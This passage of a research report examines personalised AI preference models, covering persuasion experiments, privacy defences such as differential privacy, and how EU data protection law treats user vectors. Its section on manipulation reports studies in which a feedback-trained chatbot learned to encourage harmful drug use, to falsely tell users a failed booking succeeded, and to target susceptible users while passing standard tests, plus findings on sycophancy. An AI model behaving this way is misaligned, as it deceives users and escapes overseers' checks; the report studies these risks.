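Hackenburg and colleagues also tested "moral reframing", in which the model tries to connect its position to the listener's core moral values. This was 0.78 points less persuasive than the basic instruction. The result is some evidence against the effectiveness of value-based manipulation, but it is not decisive, because the models had no record of people's values and had to infer them from the conversation or the other details they were given. The models also said less about the issue itself when reframing. In the last experiment, they made about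 2 factual claims per conversation, compared with 22 when told to use facts.

The two studies may not disagree, because the corrected interval from the debates includes a small effect. If tailoring did help more in the debates, message length may be one reason. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't persuade people by giving them a lot of information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Its AI systems wrote 294 words per reply on average and were 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters. An AI system restricted to human message length and writing speed only tied with debaters who had trained against the AI. Choosing the right argument for the listener might matter more when messages are only one or two sentences long, but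 neither study varied both length and tailoring to test this.

The type of conversation differed too. Salvi's participants had to defend an assigned side, and they tended to move further towards it in every condition except the one with personalised GPT-4. Hackenburg's participants could tell the chatbot what they thought. A model that starts with no personal information can learn a lot about a person from what they say, so a stored profile adds less.

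Smaller experiments don't settle the question. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a personalised debating model changed people's opinions by 0.48 points on a rating scale, compared with 0.78 for a plain model, but the margin of error on the 0.48 was nearly as large as the effect. A system that combined personalisation with fabricated statistics did better than the plain model. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the findings on personalisation "conflicting". *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* found no significant difference between families of models, but it had only three to five results for each. No one seems to have repeated Salvi's debates on a larger scale.

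A company that relied on an inaccurate preference model could push people away from the view it was promoting. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with chatbots that gave the same facts but framed them around different values. People tended to follow a chatbot whose framing suited their politics. A third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that argued for cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that argued for increases, with some hardening their original position. The pattern may not hold, since this was an exploratory study of one issue and its results leave out 178 of the 514 people recruited.

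Experiments so far suggest that basic personal details make a chatbot slightly more persuasive on average. None of them used a long record of someone's choices, which might increase persuasion more.

### Reward models trained to persuade

No published experiment appears to have used a reward function learned from one person's choices to change that person's mind. The closest test is another part of the study in *Science*, in which Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a participant's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest.

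This made open language models 2.32 points more persuasive and commercial ones 0.63 points more persuasive. In about half the conversations, the reward model also received the participant's opinions and personal details. According to the study's supplement, this information added between 0.35 and 0.94 points, depending on the experiment and the type of model. Two of the four estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

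This reward model was the same for everyone and took a description of each person as input, instead of a vector fitted to their choices. It also predicted changes of opinion, which are what a manipulator cares about, whereas the reward functions described earlier predict approval. To train a similar model, a company would need to know what its users thought before and after a conversation, which a log of the answers they picked doesn't record.

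In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave the persuader something more like a user vector. Their task used three policy proposals and a "value function" that specified how much the target liked or disliked each effect of the proposals. For AI policy, the effects were on safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader had all the information about the proposals, and the target had only some of it. To win, the persuader had to reveal the facts that favoured one proposal and withhold others.

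OpenAI's o3 was very good at persuading a program that strictly followed a value function when o3 could see that function. When it had to discover the program's values and knowledge by asking, it did no better than chance. A stored user model would spare a persuader much of that asking. But o3 also outperformed human persuaders when the targets were people, apparently by using rhetoric that doesn't depend on working out what the listener thinks. Knowing someone's exact values may therefore matter less with real people than with a perfectly consistent program. The researchers assigned the value functions, and in the experiment on people's real beliefs, the persuader saw answers to a few survey questions instead.

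*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) takes automation further by training a system to seek donations. The training uses learned predictions of how much someone will give and whether they will change their mind, and some versions of the system also take the person's personality into account. The tests used simulated conversations, so they don't show whether the method would work on real donors.

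### Who would use it

The motive is the easiest of the four conditions to meet, since advertisers and political campaigns already pay to influence people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to promote sponsored products. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products did little to protect buyers. With both in place, 55.5 per cent of participants chose a sponsored product, only slightly fewer than without them. The share fell to 40.7 per cent when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent.

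A gain of half a point might still be worth having, because a company that already has a user model can add it to a conversation at little cost. A preference model might be more useful for deciding whom to approach. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods they tested moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, but by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Some of that difference is because people who already agree have less room to move, but a campaign that could predict who disagreed would still know where to concentrate its effort. Experiments on tailoring don't measure this benefit, because they assign people to conditions at random. Legal limits on manipulative AI and political targeting could deter some companies.

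### Manipulation without a manipulator

A company can also make a chatbot manipulative without intending to, by training it to win users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

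In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it a thumbs up for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. In another set, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking failed and the user couldn't see that it had. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip.

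The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible, while the rest disapproved of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and sensible advice to the others. This is hard to catch because an average over all users would look almost normal. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety training changed little. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations before training worked better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

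The targets were easy to find in this experiment because each user came with a short written background, which for susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. A user vector might supply the same clue if it recorded a liking for reassurance. With a per-user reward function, the chatbot wouldn't have to learn whom to target, because the function for a person who rewards harmful encouragement would already score such answers highly.

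The simulated users were designed to give bad feedback, so the experiment can't show how often real users would. Studies of real systems have found a milder version of the problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. People preferred the affirming answers, so training on their ratings could make later models more sycophantic. In PRISM-X, the models tuned on people's ratings did flatter users more. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) recounts that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering.

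Some tests may exaggerate the problem by counting good manners as flattery. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, point out that validation and a positive tone are also signs of "receptiveness", a way of talking that helps people who disagree. When answers had equivalent substance, participants preferred the more receptive ones and were more willing to seek advice from whoever wrote them. A chatbot can therefore adapt its tone to a user without changing its advice, and the worrying cases are those where the advice changes.

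Giving a chatbot information about a user can change its advice, with no further training. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without this history, and checked whether the answers attributed any fault to the person asking. A memory profile drawn from the history increased agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini.

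Information about the user explains only part of the increase in agreeableness. Llama 4 Scout became 15 per cent more agreeable after synthetic conversations unrelated to the user. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the history or the profile, so a model can apparently use personal information without becoming more agreeable.

Political explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini followed a different pattern. The students rated how closely the explanations reflected their own views. The history made the explanations more like a student's views only if the model could infer that student's politics correctly. GPT-4.1 Mini did so at least roughly for 71 per cent of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 per cent. A more accurate user model could therefore lead a chatbot to reflect more people's politics back at them, even if nobody intended to influence their views.

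## Technical measures that limit what a model reveals

Whether a measure works depends on who is trying to learn about the user. An outsider might steal a file of user vectors or download a published model. Another user of the same chatbot sees only its answers, but can ask it any number of questions. The provider is the hardest to guard against because it has the user's choices, the vectors and the shared model. Encrypting the file of vectors, for example, prevents a thief who copies it from learning anything, but the provider still has the key. Researchers have tested defences on shared models, recommender systems and written profiles, but apparently not on per-user reward functions.

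### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record or one person can change what a system outputs. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record, and a training program M that adds random noise. The program satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The symbol ∈ means "is in". ε (epsilon) limits how much the record can affect the result, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Roughly speaking, δ (delta) is a tiny probability that the guarantee fails, and some methods set it to zero.

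Under differential privacy with ε at 1 and δ at 0, changing one record makes any result at most about 2.72 (e¹) times as likely. If an attacker initially thinks a user was equally likely to have picked the answer for abortion rights or the one against, nothing they do with the trained model can raise their confidence in either answer above about 73 per cent. With ε at 15, the factor is about 3.3 million, and the attacker could become practically certain.

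Anyone can process a differentially private result further without weakening the guarantee, as long as they don't go back to the data. But each new use of the data adds to the total privacy loss, which is measured by ε. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) sets out the basic composition rule, under which two results with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of 2. More refined accounting can give a lower total.

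### One choice or a whole person

A privacy guarantee covers only what counts as a record, which in preference research is often a single choice. Label privacy hides which of two answers a person picked but treats the prompt and both answers as public. This suits paid raters, who judge prepared prompts, better than it suits ordinary users, whose prompts can reveal more than their choices. Cho and Sun give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about drugs for early-onset Parkinson's disease. Their method therefore protects the whole comparison, including the text.

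Applying differential privacy to each comparison gives much weaker protection than applying it to everything a person contributes. If someone makes 15 comparisons, each with an ε of 1, their total ε can reach 15, which is no practical protection.

A user vector can't be very useful if it has a strong differential privacy guarantee covering all of the person's data. If ε is 1, a supporter of abortion rights can be at most 2.72 times as likely as an opponent to get any particular vector, so the vectors could hardly distinguish the two. Differential privacy works better for the base reward functions, φ, because many people's choices shape them. The company could then compute each person's weights, λ_u, without noise, but would have to protect them in some other way.

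### Outsiders who obtain the shared model

The usual method for training a model with differential privacy, DP-SGD, caps the influence of every record at each step and adds noise to all the numbers it is adjusting. This works badly for large language models because the noise affects millions or billions of numbers.

PrivDPO, the method in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, adds much less noise because it protects only which answer the person chose. With ε at 1, it has a 73 per cent chance of taking a larger step towards the chosen answer than ordinary DPO would, and a 27 per cent chance of stepping away from it. If the model has no preference between the two answers yet, the step size is 0.5 for ordinary DPO and 1.08 in either direction for PrivDPO. PrivDPO's average step is still 0.5 towards the chosen answer, so the errors largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

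The guarantee depends on how the model is trained. PrivDPO uses each comparison once; three passes through the data would triple ε. Developers usually prepare a model for DPO by training it on the preferred answers alone, but this would reveal which answers people chose. The researchers instead trained it equally on both answers.

Cho and Sun instead reduce the noise by freezing the language model inside the reward model, training only the final scoring layer and adding all the noise there. Using the finished reward model to pick among a public language model's answers causes no further privacy loss, because this step doesn't use the original comparisons.

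The table shows how often each method favoured the answer a person had preferred, on comparisons held back from training. All the comparisons came from the same public Anthropic dataset, but the language models and test sets differed, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | ε | Accuracy with privacy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivDPO, three language models | One choice | 1 | 59.8–64.9% | 62.5–66.2% |
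| DPO with DP-SGD | One whole comparison | 16 | 55% | 64% |
| Cho and Sun's reward model | One whole comparison | 1 | 59.4% | No comparison |

PrivDPO lowers performance by one to three percentage points. Cho and Sun compared their method only with other private methods, which scored 52 to 53 per cent, so the loss from adding privacy is unclear. Their method's accuracy barely changed between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2, which suggests that the frozen language model limited accuracy more than the noise did.

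Privacy protection also adds less error when there is more data. In Cho and Sun's theoretical bound, the added error is about 1/(nε²) times the ordinary error, where n is the number of comparisons. With ε at 0.1, the added error is about 0.3 per cent of the ordinary error for 32,000 comparisons, but almost seven times the ordinary error for 15. A shared model can therefore tolerate noise that would ruin a reward function fitted to one person.

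An attack that tried to guess the choices in the training data suggests that the protection works in practice. Ordinary DPO improved the attacker's guesses about those choices by 7 to 10 percentage points more than its guesses about new comparisons. With PrivDPO at an ε of 0.5, the difference was below one point.

Some measures make attacks less successful but don't guarantee protection. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) added invented comparisons in which the preferred answer withheld a private identifier and the rejected one disclosed it. The AUC of a membership test fell from 0.80 to about 0.6, but not for every type of comparison in the data. A different attack might still succeed, whereas differential privacy limits all attacks, including unknown ones.

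### Other users who ask questions

Another user can't inspect the shared model, but its answers may reveal something about the training data. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) describes an attacker who wants to know whether a particular comparison was in that data. The attacker writes prompts likely to produce answers like the two in the comparison, sends them repeatedly and counts how often each kind of answer comes back.

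The PrivBoN defence applies to chatbots that write several answers and show the one with the highest reward score. It adds random noise to each score before the chatbot picks. The noise has scale 2Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one individual's data can change any score. If Δ is 0.1 and ε is 1, the scale is 0.2. With two answers, the chatbot then picks the one with the higher original score 73 per cent of the time if the original scores differ by 0.2, and 99 per cent of the time if they differ by 1.

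This noise doesn't always make the answers worse. Reward models make mistakes, and always picking the highest-scoring answer favours those that the model overrates, so a little randomness helps anyway. In one of the paper's examples, privacy doesn't reduce quality as long as ε is above about 0.8. But that threshold depends on how well the language model's own answers cover the good ones, which a company can't readily measure. The researchers designed a second method, PrivITP, that doesn't require knowing this coverage. They tested both methods on mathematics and general knowledge questions, so the results are only weak evidence of how the methods perform on questions where people's values differ.

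The guarantee also applies to each answer separately. Under basic composition, a hundred answers with an ε of 1 each have a total ε of 100, although PrivITP can answer substantially more questions for the same total.

PrivBoN would not work well on a per-user reward function, because one person's choices determine nearly everything about it. Noise large enough to hide the difference between two users' scores would also hide the personalisation.

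### Hiding choices from the provider

PrivDPO and PrivBoN both assume that the company sees the real choices and can be trusted to add the noise. Randomized response adds it on the user's device, before the company sees anything. The device reports the real choice with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite choice otherwise. With ε at 1, it tells the truth with probability 0.73. The company can't be sure about any single report, and the user can plausibly deny each one.

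The company can still learn about a stable disposition from many reports. If a user picks the answer that defends tradition in all 15 of their comparisons, on average 11 of the 15 reports will favour tradition, and a majority will do so 97 per cent of the time. If the user picks tradition in only three comparisons out of four, a majority of reports will still favour it about 82 per cent of the time.

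To limit the person's total ε to 1 under basic composition, the device would have to use an ε of 1/15 for each choice. It would then report the person's true choice only 52 per cent of the time.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, worked out what randomized response costs when fitting a reward function with d weights to n comparisons. A training program that knows how often reports are false can correct for them on average, but an extra error remains, proportional to

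1/(e^ε − 1) × √(d/n)

Lowering ε from 1 to 1/15 makes this extra error about 25 times as large, and the company would need about 600 times as many comparisons to compensate. If the company sees the real choices and adds the noise itself, the extra error shrinks in proportion to the number of comparisons rather than its square root, so a hundred times as many comparisons reduce it a hundredfold instead of tenfold. These results come from proofs and simulations on synthetic data. In PrivDPO's tests on real comparisons, randomized response with an ε of 1 was 58.8 to 62.7 per cent accurate, slightly below PrivDPO.

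If the correction for false reports lets a company recover a user's weights well enough to tailor answers to that user, the company can also use those weights to infer the user's dispositions.

### Removing one sensitive attribute

A user might not mind a company knowing their taste in films but still not want it to work out their politics. *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics* (Ioannidis, Montanari and colleagues, 2014) presents a protocol for recommender systems that hides one chosen attribute from the provider.

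Suppose Republicans give a television programme 4 stars on average and Democrats give it 3. The company publishes half the gap, 0.5. A Republican's device subtracts 0.5 from its owner's rating before sending it, and a Democrat's adds 0.5, so the ratings sent average 3.5 for both parties. The adjusted ratings still reflect individual taste, since a Republican who gives the programme 5 stars sends 4.5.

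Which films someone has rated can also be revealing. If men are twice as likely as women to have rated a war film, a man's device withholds that rating half the time, so that men and women share it at the same rate.

On MovieLens, the AUC for inferring gender fell from 0.82 to 0.54 with one standard classifier. On a small set of television ratings, inferring political party became no better than guessing. Errors in predicting ratings rose by only 2 to 5 per cent. Ioannidis and colleagues proved that no other protocol that hides the attribute completely can be more accurate, provided that the attribute only shifts each rating by a fixed amount. If it affects ratings in more complicated ways, a classifier might still detect it. The company must also publish the true gaps. A choice between two answers is harder to adjust by half a point than a star rating.

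A company can also remove an attribute from the user vectors themselves, which protects users if an outsider steals the vectors. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this while the recommender is training. It repeatedly computes a common distribution that lies between, say, men's vectors and women's, and pulls both groups towards it. Once the two distributions match, a classifier can't tell them apart. On four datasets, RAID outperformed earlier defences, including ones that alter the vectors only after training and so can't use the training data to keep the recommendations accurate.

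RAID does not hide attributes such as gender or politics from the provider, which must already know them for many users to apply it. It also needs a separate training objective for each attribute, so vectors with gender removed can still reveal age.

Removing an attribute works well when it has little effect on what people like, as with gender and films, but not when it largely determines the preference. Suppose users belong to two religious groups of equal size, and 90 per cent of one group but only 10 per cent of the other prefer answer A to a question about abortion. If the vectors have the same distribution in both groups, a model that uses only them must predict A equally often in each. Its predictions can then be right for at most 60 per cent of users, while predictions based on religion alone would be right for 90 per cent. For questions like this, a company cannot hide the attribute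 without making its predictions much less accurate.

### Keeping the user model on the device

If a user's weights stay on their phone, the server can send several answers to each prompt, along with each answer's scores on the base reward functions, and the phone can use the weights to pick the best one. The company then doesn't have to hand over its scoring model.

The company would still learn something if the conversation continued. The server needs the answer the user saw in order to write the next reply, and that answer is the one the phone ranked first. After many such rankings, the company could estimate the weights. Keeping the weights on the phone also doesn't hide them from people who see the assistant's personalised emails, such as a hotel clerk.

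*Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi, 2026) tested a method that keeps a user's written profile from the server. A large model on the server drafts a few words at a time without access to the profile. A small model on the user's device, which has access to it, accepts the draft up to the first word that doesn't suit the user and replaces that word. The server continues from there. If the replacement contains an identifying detail, the device sends the server a placeholder instead.

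The small model wrote only about 9 per cent of each answer, and the answers scored 90 to 96 per cent as high as those from a large model that could read the whole profile. The method still sends the question to the server. In attacks that tried to link answers to users or infer their attributes, it leaked 1.5 to 3.5 per cent more than sending the question alone.

Sending the provider a scrambled profile would not give the same protection. Salemi points out that if the profile still works for personalisation, the provider can use it to answer its own questions without the user knowing. It can do the same with a user vector, as in the search for strike sympathisers. Homomorphic encryption would let a server compute on a profile without being able to read it, but it often makes the computation more than a thousand times slower.

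### Editing and deleting what a company keeps

A profile in plain language lets users find and correct mistakes. For example, a student who practised one side of a debate could delete a line that mistook that side for the student's own view. Readable profiles can also keep most of the useful information from people's ratings, as Sorensen and colleagues' value profiles did. However, a thief or an investigator can read them as easily as the user can.

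A company could also label the base reward functions and let users change their weights, but this would not reliably hide a preference. If people who like answers that defend tradition also tend to like formal ones, a classifier might still infer a user's preference for tradition from a high weight on "formal" after the user sets "tradition" to zero. The user's next few choices could also raise the "tradition" weight again unless the company locks it.

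Keeping data for only a short time limits what a thief can steal or a court can demand. A company can update a user's weights after each choice and then delete the comparison. The weights still summarise the deleted choices, so they need to expire too. One option is to shrink them by 10 per cent a month, which would leave 28 per cent of an old preference after a year without new choices. Deleting the comparisons means the company has to question users again whenever it replaces the base reward functions.

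Deleting a person's data is harder once it has shaped a shared model, because the company must also remove the data's influence from the trained model, which is called unlearning. If a user joined after the company froze the base reward functions φ, their choices never affected φ, so deleting their weights λ_u and stored comparisons is enough. If the company deletes only λ_u, it can recompute the weights from the comparisons.

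Deleting a user's weights, λ_u, does not remove any influence their comparisons had on the base reward functions, φ, during training. If a few users kept picking answers that quoted scripture, and training produced a base reward function that tracks scripture, that function would still score answers for everyone after those users deleted their weights.

One person's influence on φ is probably small in most cases. Verhoeven and colleagues rarely found high memorization, which measures the difference that unlearning has to remove. However, their models had no per-user weights. A φ trained on few people, or on a few with unusual preferences, could also retain more.

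The surest way to remove someone's influence is to retrain φ without their comparisons and then refit every other user's weights. A company can do this only if it has kept the raw comparisons of everyone else who contributed to φ. Faster methods adjust the trained model instead, but they usually only approximate the result of retraining.

A company could avoid the problem by training the base reward functions, φ, with a differential privacy guarantee that covers all of each person's data. The functions would then be nearly the same with or without any one contributor, leaving little to unlearn. How much accuracy per-user reward functions would lose is unknown, and PrivDPO leaves protection of whole users to future work.

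## When a preference model counts as personal data

In the European Union, data protection law usually still applies to user vectors after a company strips the names from them or encrypts them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Anything that meets every part of this definition brings legal duties. A user vector may meet it even if the shared base reward functions, or a language model trained on the same clicks, do not.

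### Information relating to a person

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the first half of the definition broadly in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked to see his marked script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data. Information includes opinions and assessments, and it relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them.

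A user vector resembles the examiner's comments because it is a company's assessment of a person based on what they did. It contains an estimate of which answers the user will pick, the company uses it to choose answers for them, and it changes what they see. Any one of these links would be enough for the vector to relate to the user. If the encoder has collapsed and gives every user the same numbers, the vector contains no information about any of them, but it might still relate to a user through its purpose.

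A preference model can be personal data even if nobody can read its numbers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), information can relate to a person even in a format that only a machine can read. Statistically inferred data can also be personal data when it is inaccurate, so the law still protects a student if a model wrongly infers their convictions from arguments they made for debating practice.

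The closest precedent for the clicks themselves is the CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), or *SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without the authors' names. The Court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions, without any need to examine their content, purpose or effect. The CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), describes such opinions as "necessarily closely linked" to the person.

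Choosing between two answers about abortion looks like an opinion in this sense, while choosing the shorter of two soup recipes may not. In *SRB*, both sides accepted that the comments were opinions. The distinction matters little in practice, because if a company keeps the recipe choice to predict the same person's later choices, that purpose links the choice to the person.

The person must also be a living human being. The GDPR doesn't protect companies, and it leaves the data of the dead to national law. A shared family account is a harder case, because its vector mixes several people's choices and may not describe any of them well.

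A vector stored under a customer's account easily meets the last requirement, that the person is identified or identifiable. Signing up under an invented name changes little, because the GDPR's examples of identifiers include online ones. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court held that the changing internet addresses of a website's visitors could be personal data for the site's operator, which had legal means of getting identifying details from others. *IAB Europe* (2024) concerned a string of characters that recorded which uses of their data a person had agreed to, which is closer to a user vector. The Court held that this string was personal data if someone could reasonably link it to an identifier such as an internet address.

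### A vector without a name

Suppose the company pseudonymises the vectors by replacing each account with a random code and keeping the list that links codes to accounts, then sends the vectors to a research partner. They remain personal data for the company because it can still reconnect them to people. Before *SRB*, it was unclear whether they were also personal data for a partner that lacked the list.

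Each comment that Deloitte received had a random 33-digit code, and only the Single Resolution Board could trace the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, argued that the comments were personal data for everyone because a key to the codes existed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) supported this view and warned that organisations could otherwise share, publish or export pseudonymised data without restriction.

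The CJEU held that pseudonymised data might not count as personal data for a recipient that can neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify people in some other way, such as by cross-checking with other data. One reason was that the law includes duties towards the person, such as informing them, which an organisation can't carry out if it has no way of knowing who the person is.

*SRB* concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data as the GDPR does, and courts must interpret the two definitions in the same way.

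Whether a nameless vector is personal data for the partner therefore depends on what else the partner has. With only a file of eight-number vectors, it probably couldn't identify anyone. If it also had the base reward functions and some of a person's choices, it might be able to pick out that person's vector, as the thief in the earlier example tried to do.

The Court disregards a risk of identification as insignificant only if the law prohibits identifying the person or if doing so would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. It isn't clear that a contractual promise not to identify anyone counts as a legal prohibition. The test also depends on the technology available at the time. Because language models have made re-identification easier, data that was anonymous in a partner's hands a few years ago may not be now.

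The partner also can't freely pass the vectors on. The Court relied on an earlier case about vehicle identification numbers, which can't be linked to a person until they reach someone who can look up the owner. If the partner gave its vectors to an advertising company that could match them to people, they would count as personal data for that transfer and for anything the company then did with them. This addresses much of the EDPB's concern about unrestricted sharing, but only if the partner considers whether the next recipient can match the vectors to people.

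When the chatbot company collects users' data, it has to tell them who will receive it, even if its partner can't identify them, because the data is personal from the company's own point of view at that moment. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment, which had assessed this duty from Deloitte's point of view.

### Shared functions and trained models

The base reward functions and the language model aren't specific to any one user, but people's choices shaped both. In response to a question from Ireland's data protection authority, the European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data can itself count as personal data, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in its parameters. Authorities have to decide case by case.

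A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people whose data trained it, or obtain such data by asking it questions. This must be true for each of those people, taking into account all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

Some models can never count as anonymous. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice. A personal LoRA add-on and a complete per-user reward function are similar, since their purpose is to reproduce one user's preferences. Although a reward function predicts new choices rather than repeating old ones, a prediction of what a particular person will choose is also information about that person.

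There is a stronger case that the base functions alone are anonymous. A function that tracks quotations from scripture, for example, shows that some people liked or disliked them, but not who those people were. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that high memorisation was rare in the ordinary reward models they tested. However, a company would weaken its claim that the functions are anonymous if it published them with the vectors of the people who supplied the training data.

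The EDPB lists evidence that authorities can consider, including measures against overfitting, differential privacy, the ratio of training data to parameters, and tests against membership and attribute inference. A company with per-user reward functions would have to run most of these tests itself, since nobody has published them. Passing would help, but the EDPB notes that a successful test shows resistance only to the attacks it covered.

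A language model trained directly on comparisons is harder to call anonymous. The strongest attack on DPO-trained models was very good at detecting whether a comparison had been in the training data. Detecting a comparison about sorting a list in Python doesn't identify anyone, but detecting the software engineer's prompt about Parkinson's disease, mentioned earlier, could. The EDPB's test has to hold for everyone in the training data, so a few memorable prompts could make a model fail it even if attacks have a low average success rate.

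Access also matters. The EDPB accepts that an authority might reach different conclusions about a model that anyone can download and one that only a company's employees can use. Someone who downloads a model can, for instance, see the probabilities that the membership attack needed.

The opinion guides authorities but doesn't bind the Court. It also predates *SRB*, in which the Court held that the right point of view for judging identifiability depends on the circumstances. A business that downloads a model might now argue that the model is anonymous in its own hands, whatever a specialist could extract from it. That argument would be weaker for the developer that published the model, because publishing it makes it available to specialists as well.

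### When inferred facts get stricter protection

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special category data unless an exception applies. The categories include data "revealing" political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health or sexual orientation. Data can fall into these categories even if nobody stated the facts outright.

The leading case is *OT* (C-184/20), which the Court decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to file a declaration of interests, and an ethics commission would publish parts of it online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Readers could often deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from that name, and the Court held that this indirect disclosure was enough to make publication a use of special category data.

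In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, July 2023), the Court applied similar reasoning to behaviour. Meta had been linking people's visits to other websites and apps with their Facebook accounts. The Court held that this involves special category data if it can reveal sensitive facts about them, for example through visits to sites aimed at people of a particular political or sexual orientation. It doesn't matter whether the facts are correct or whether the company was looking for them.

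The EDPB quotes two other parts of the judgment that affect chatbots. First, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A year of someone's prompts will very often mention an illness, a vote or a prayer, so the raw comparisons are likely to fall under Article 9. Second, the exception for facts that people have made public themselves requires a clear, deliberate act of making them available to everybody, and clicking on an answer in a private chat isn't such an act.

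If a company runs a classifier on its vectors and records that a user is probably conservative, it has created special category data, even if the classification is wrong. Labelling a base reward function "opposes abortion" would probably also create such data about every user with a large weight on it.

### Politics that nobody has predicted

The case is harder when a company fits vectors only to personalise answers and never looks for users' politics, but a classifier could predict their politics from the vectors. The vectors are personal data either way, and the dispute is whether they also fall under Article 9.

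There is a good argument that they do. In *OT*, the Court didn't ask whether any reader had made the deduction, and in *Meta*, it held that the company's aims were irrelevant. In October 2024, in a case about medicines sold online, it held that a customer's order is health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer. The purpose of the law also supports this reading, because a search like the one for strike sympathisers is quick, and protection that began only once somebody ran it would come too late.

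The argument against treating a preference vector as data "revealing" a user's politics is that the inference is less direct than in *OT*, where anyone who reads a partner's name can make the deduction in one step. To infer politics from a vector, the company may need a group of other users who have disclosed their politics, a classifier trained on them, and some tolerance for error.

A very broad reading of "special category data" would include almost everything. Someone's ratings of television programmes can help predict their political party, so if statistical correlation were enough, a list of favourite programmes would be special category data, and the stricter rules would no longer be an exception. Some predictions also barely improve on guessing, and it would be odd to say that they reveal an opinion, but the Court has never set a threshold for how accurate a prediction must be.

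The broad reading also creates a practical problem, because a careful company would have to collect the kind of data it wants to avoid holding. To find out whether its vectors predict politics, the company needs to know the politics of some of its users, which is special category data. Methods such as RAID, which remove an attribute from the vectors, need the same data.

Whether Article 9 applies seems to depend on how directly the company could infer a user's politics from what it already has. If its base functions separate a left-wing answer from a right-wing one, the company can score two such answers for any user without training a classifier. That is close to the single step in *OT*, so Article 9 should apply if the predictions are reasonably accurate. If the functions track only bluntness and length, which correlate only weakly with users' politics, the vector reveals very little about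 them. No published experiment shows which description fits a realistic system, and the Court hasn't ruled on anything like a user vector.

### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person, even if someone else could. It also wouldn't become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify them.

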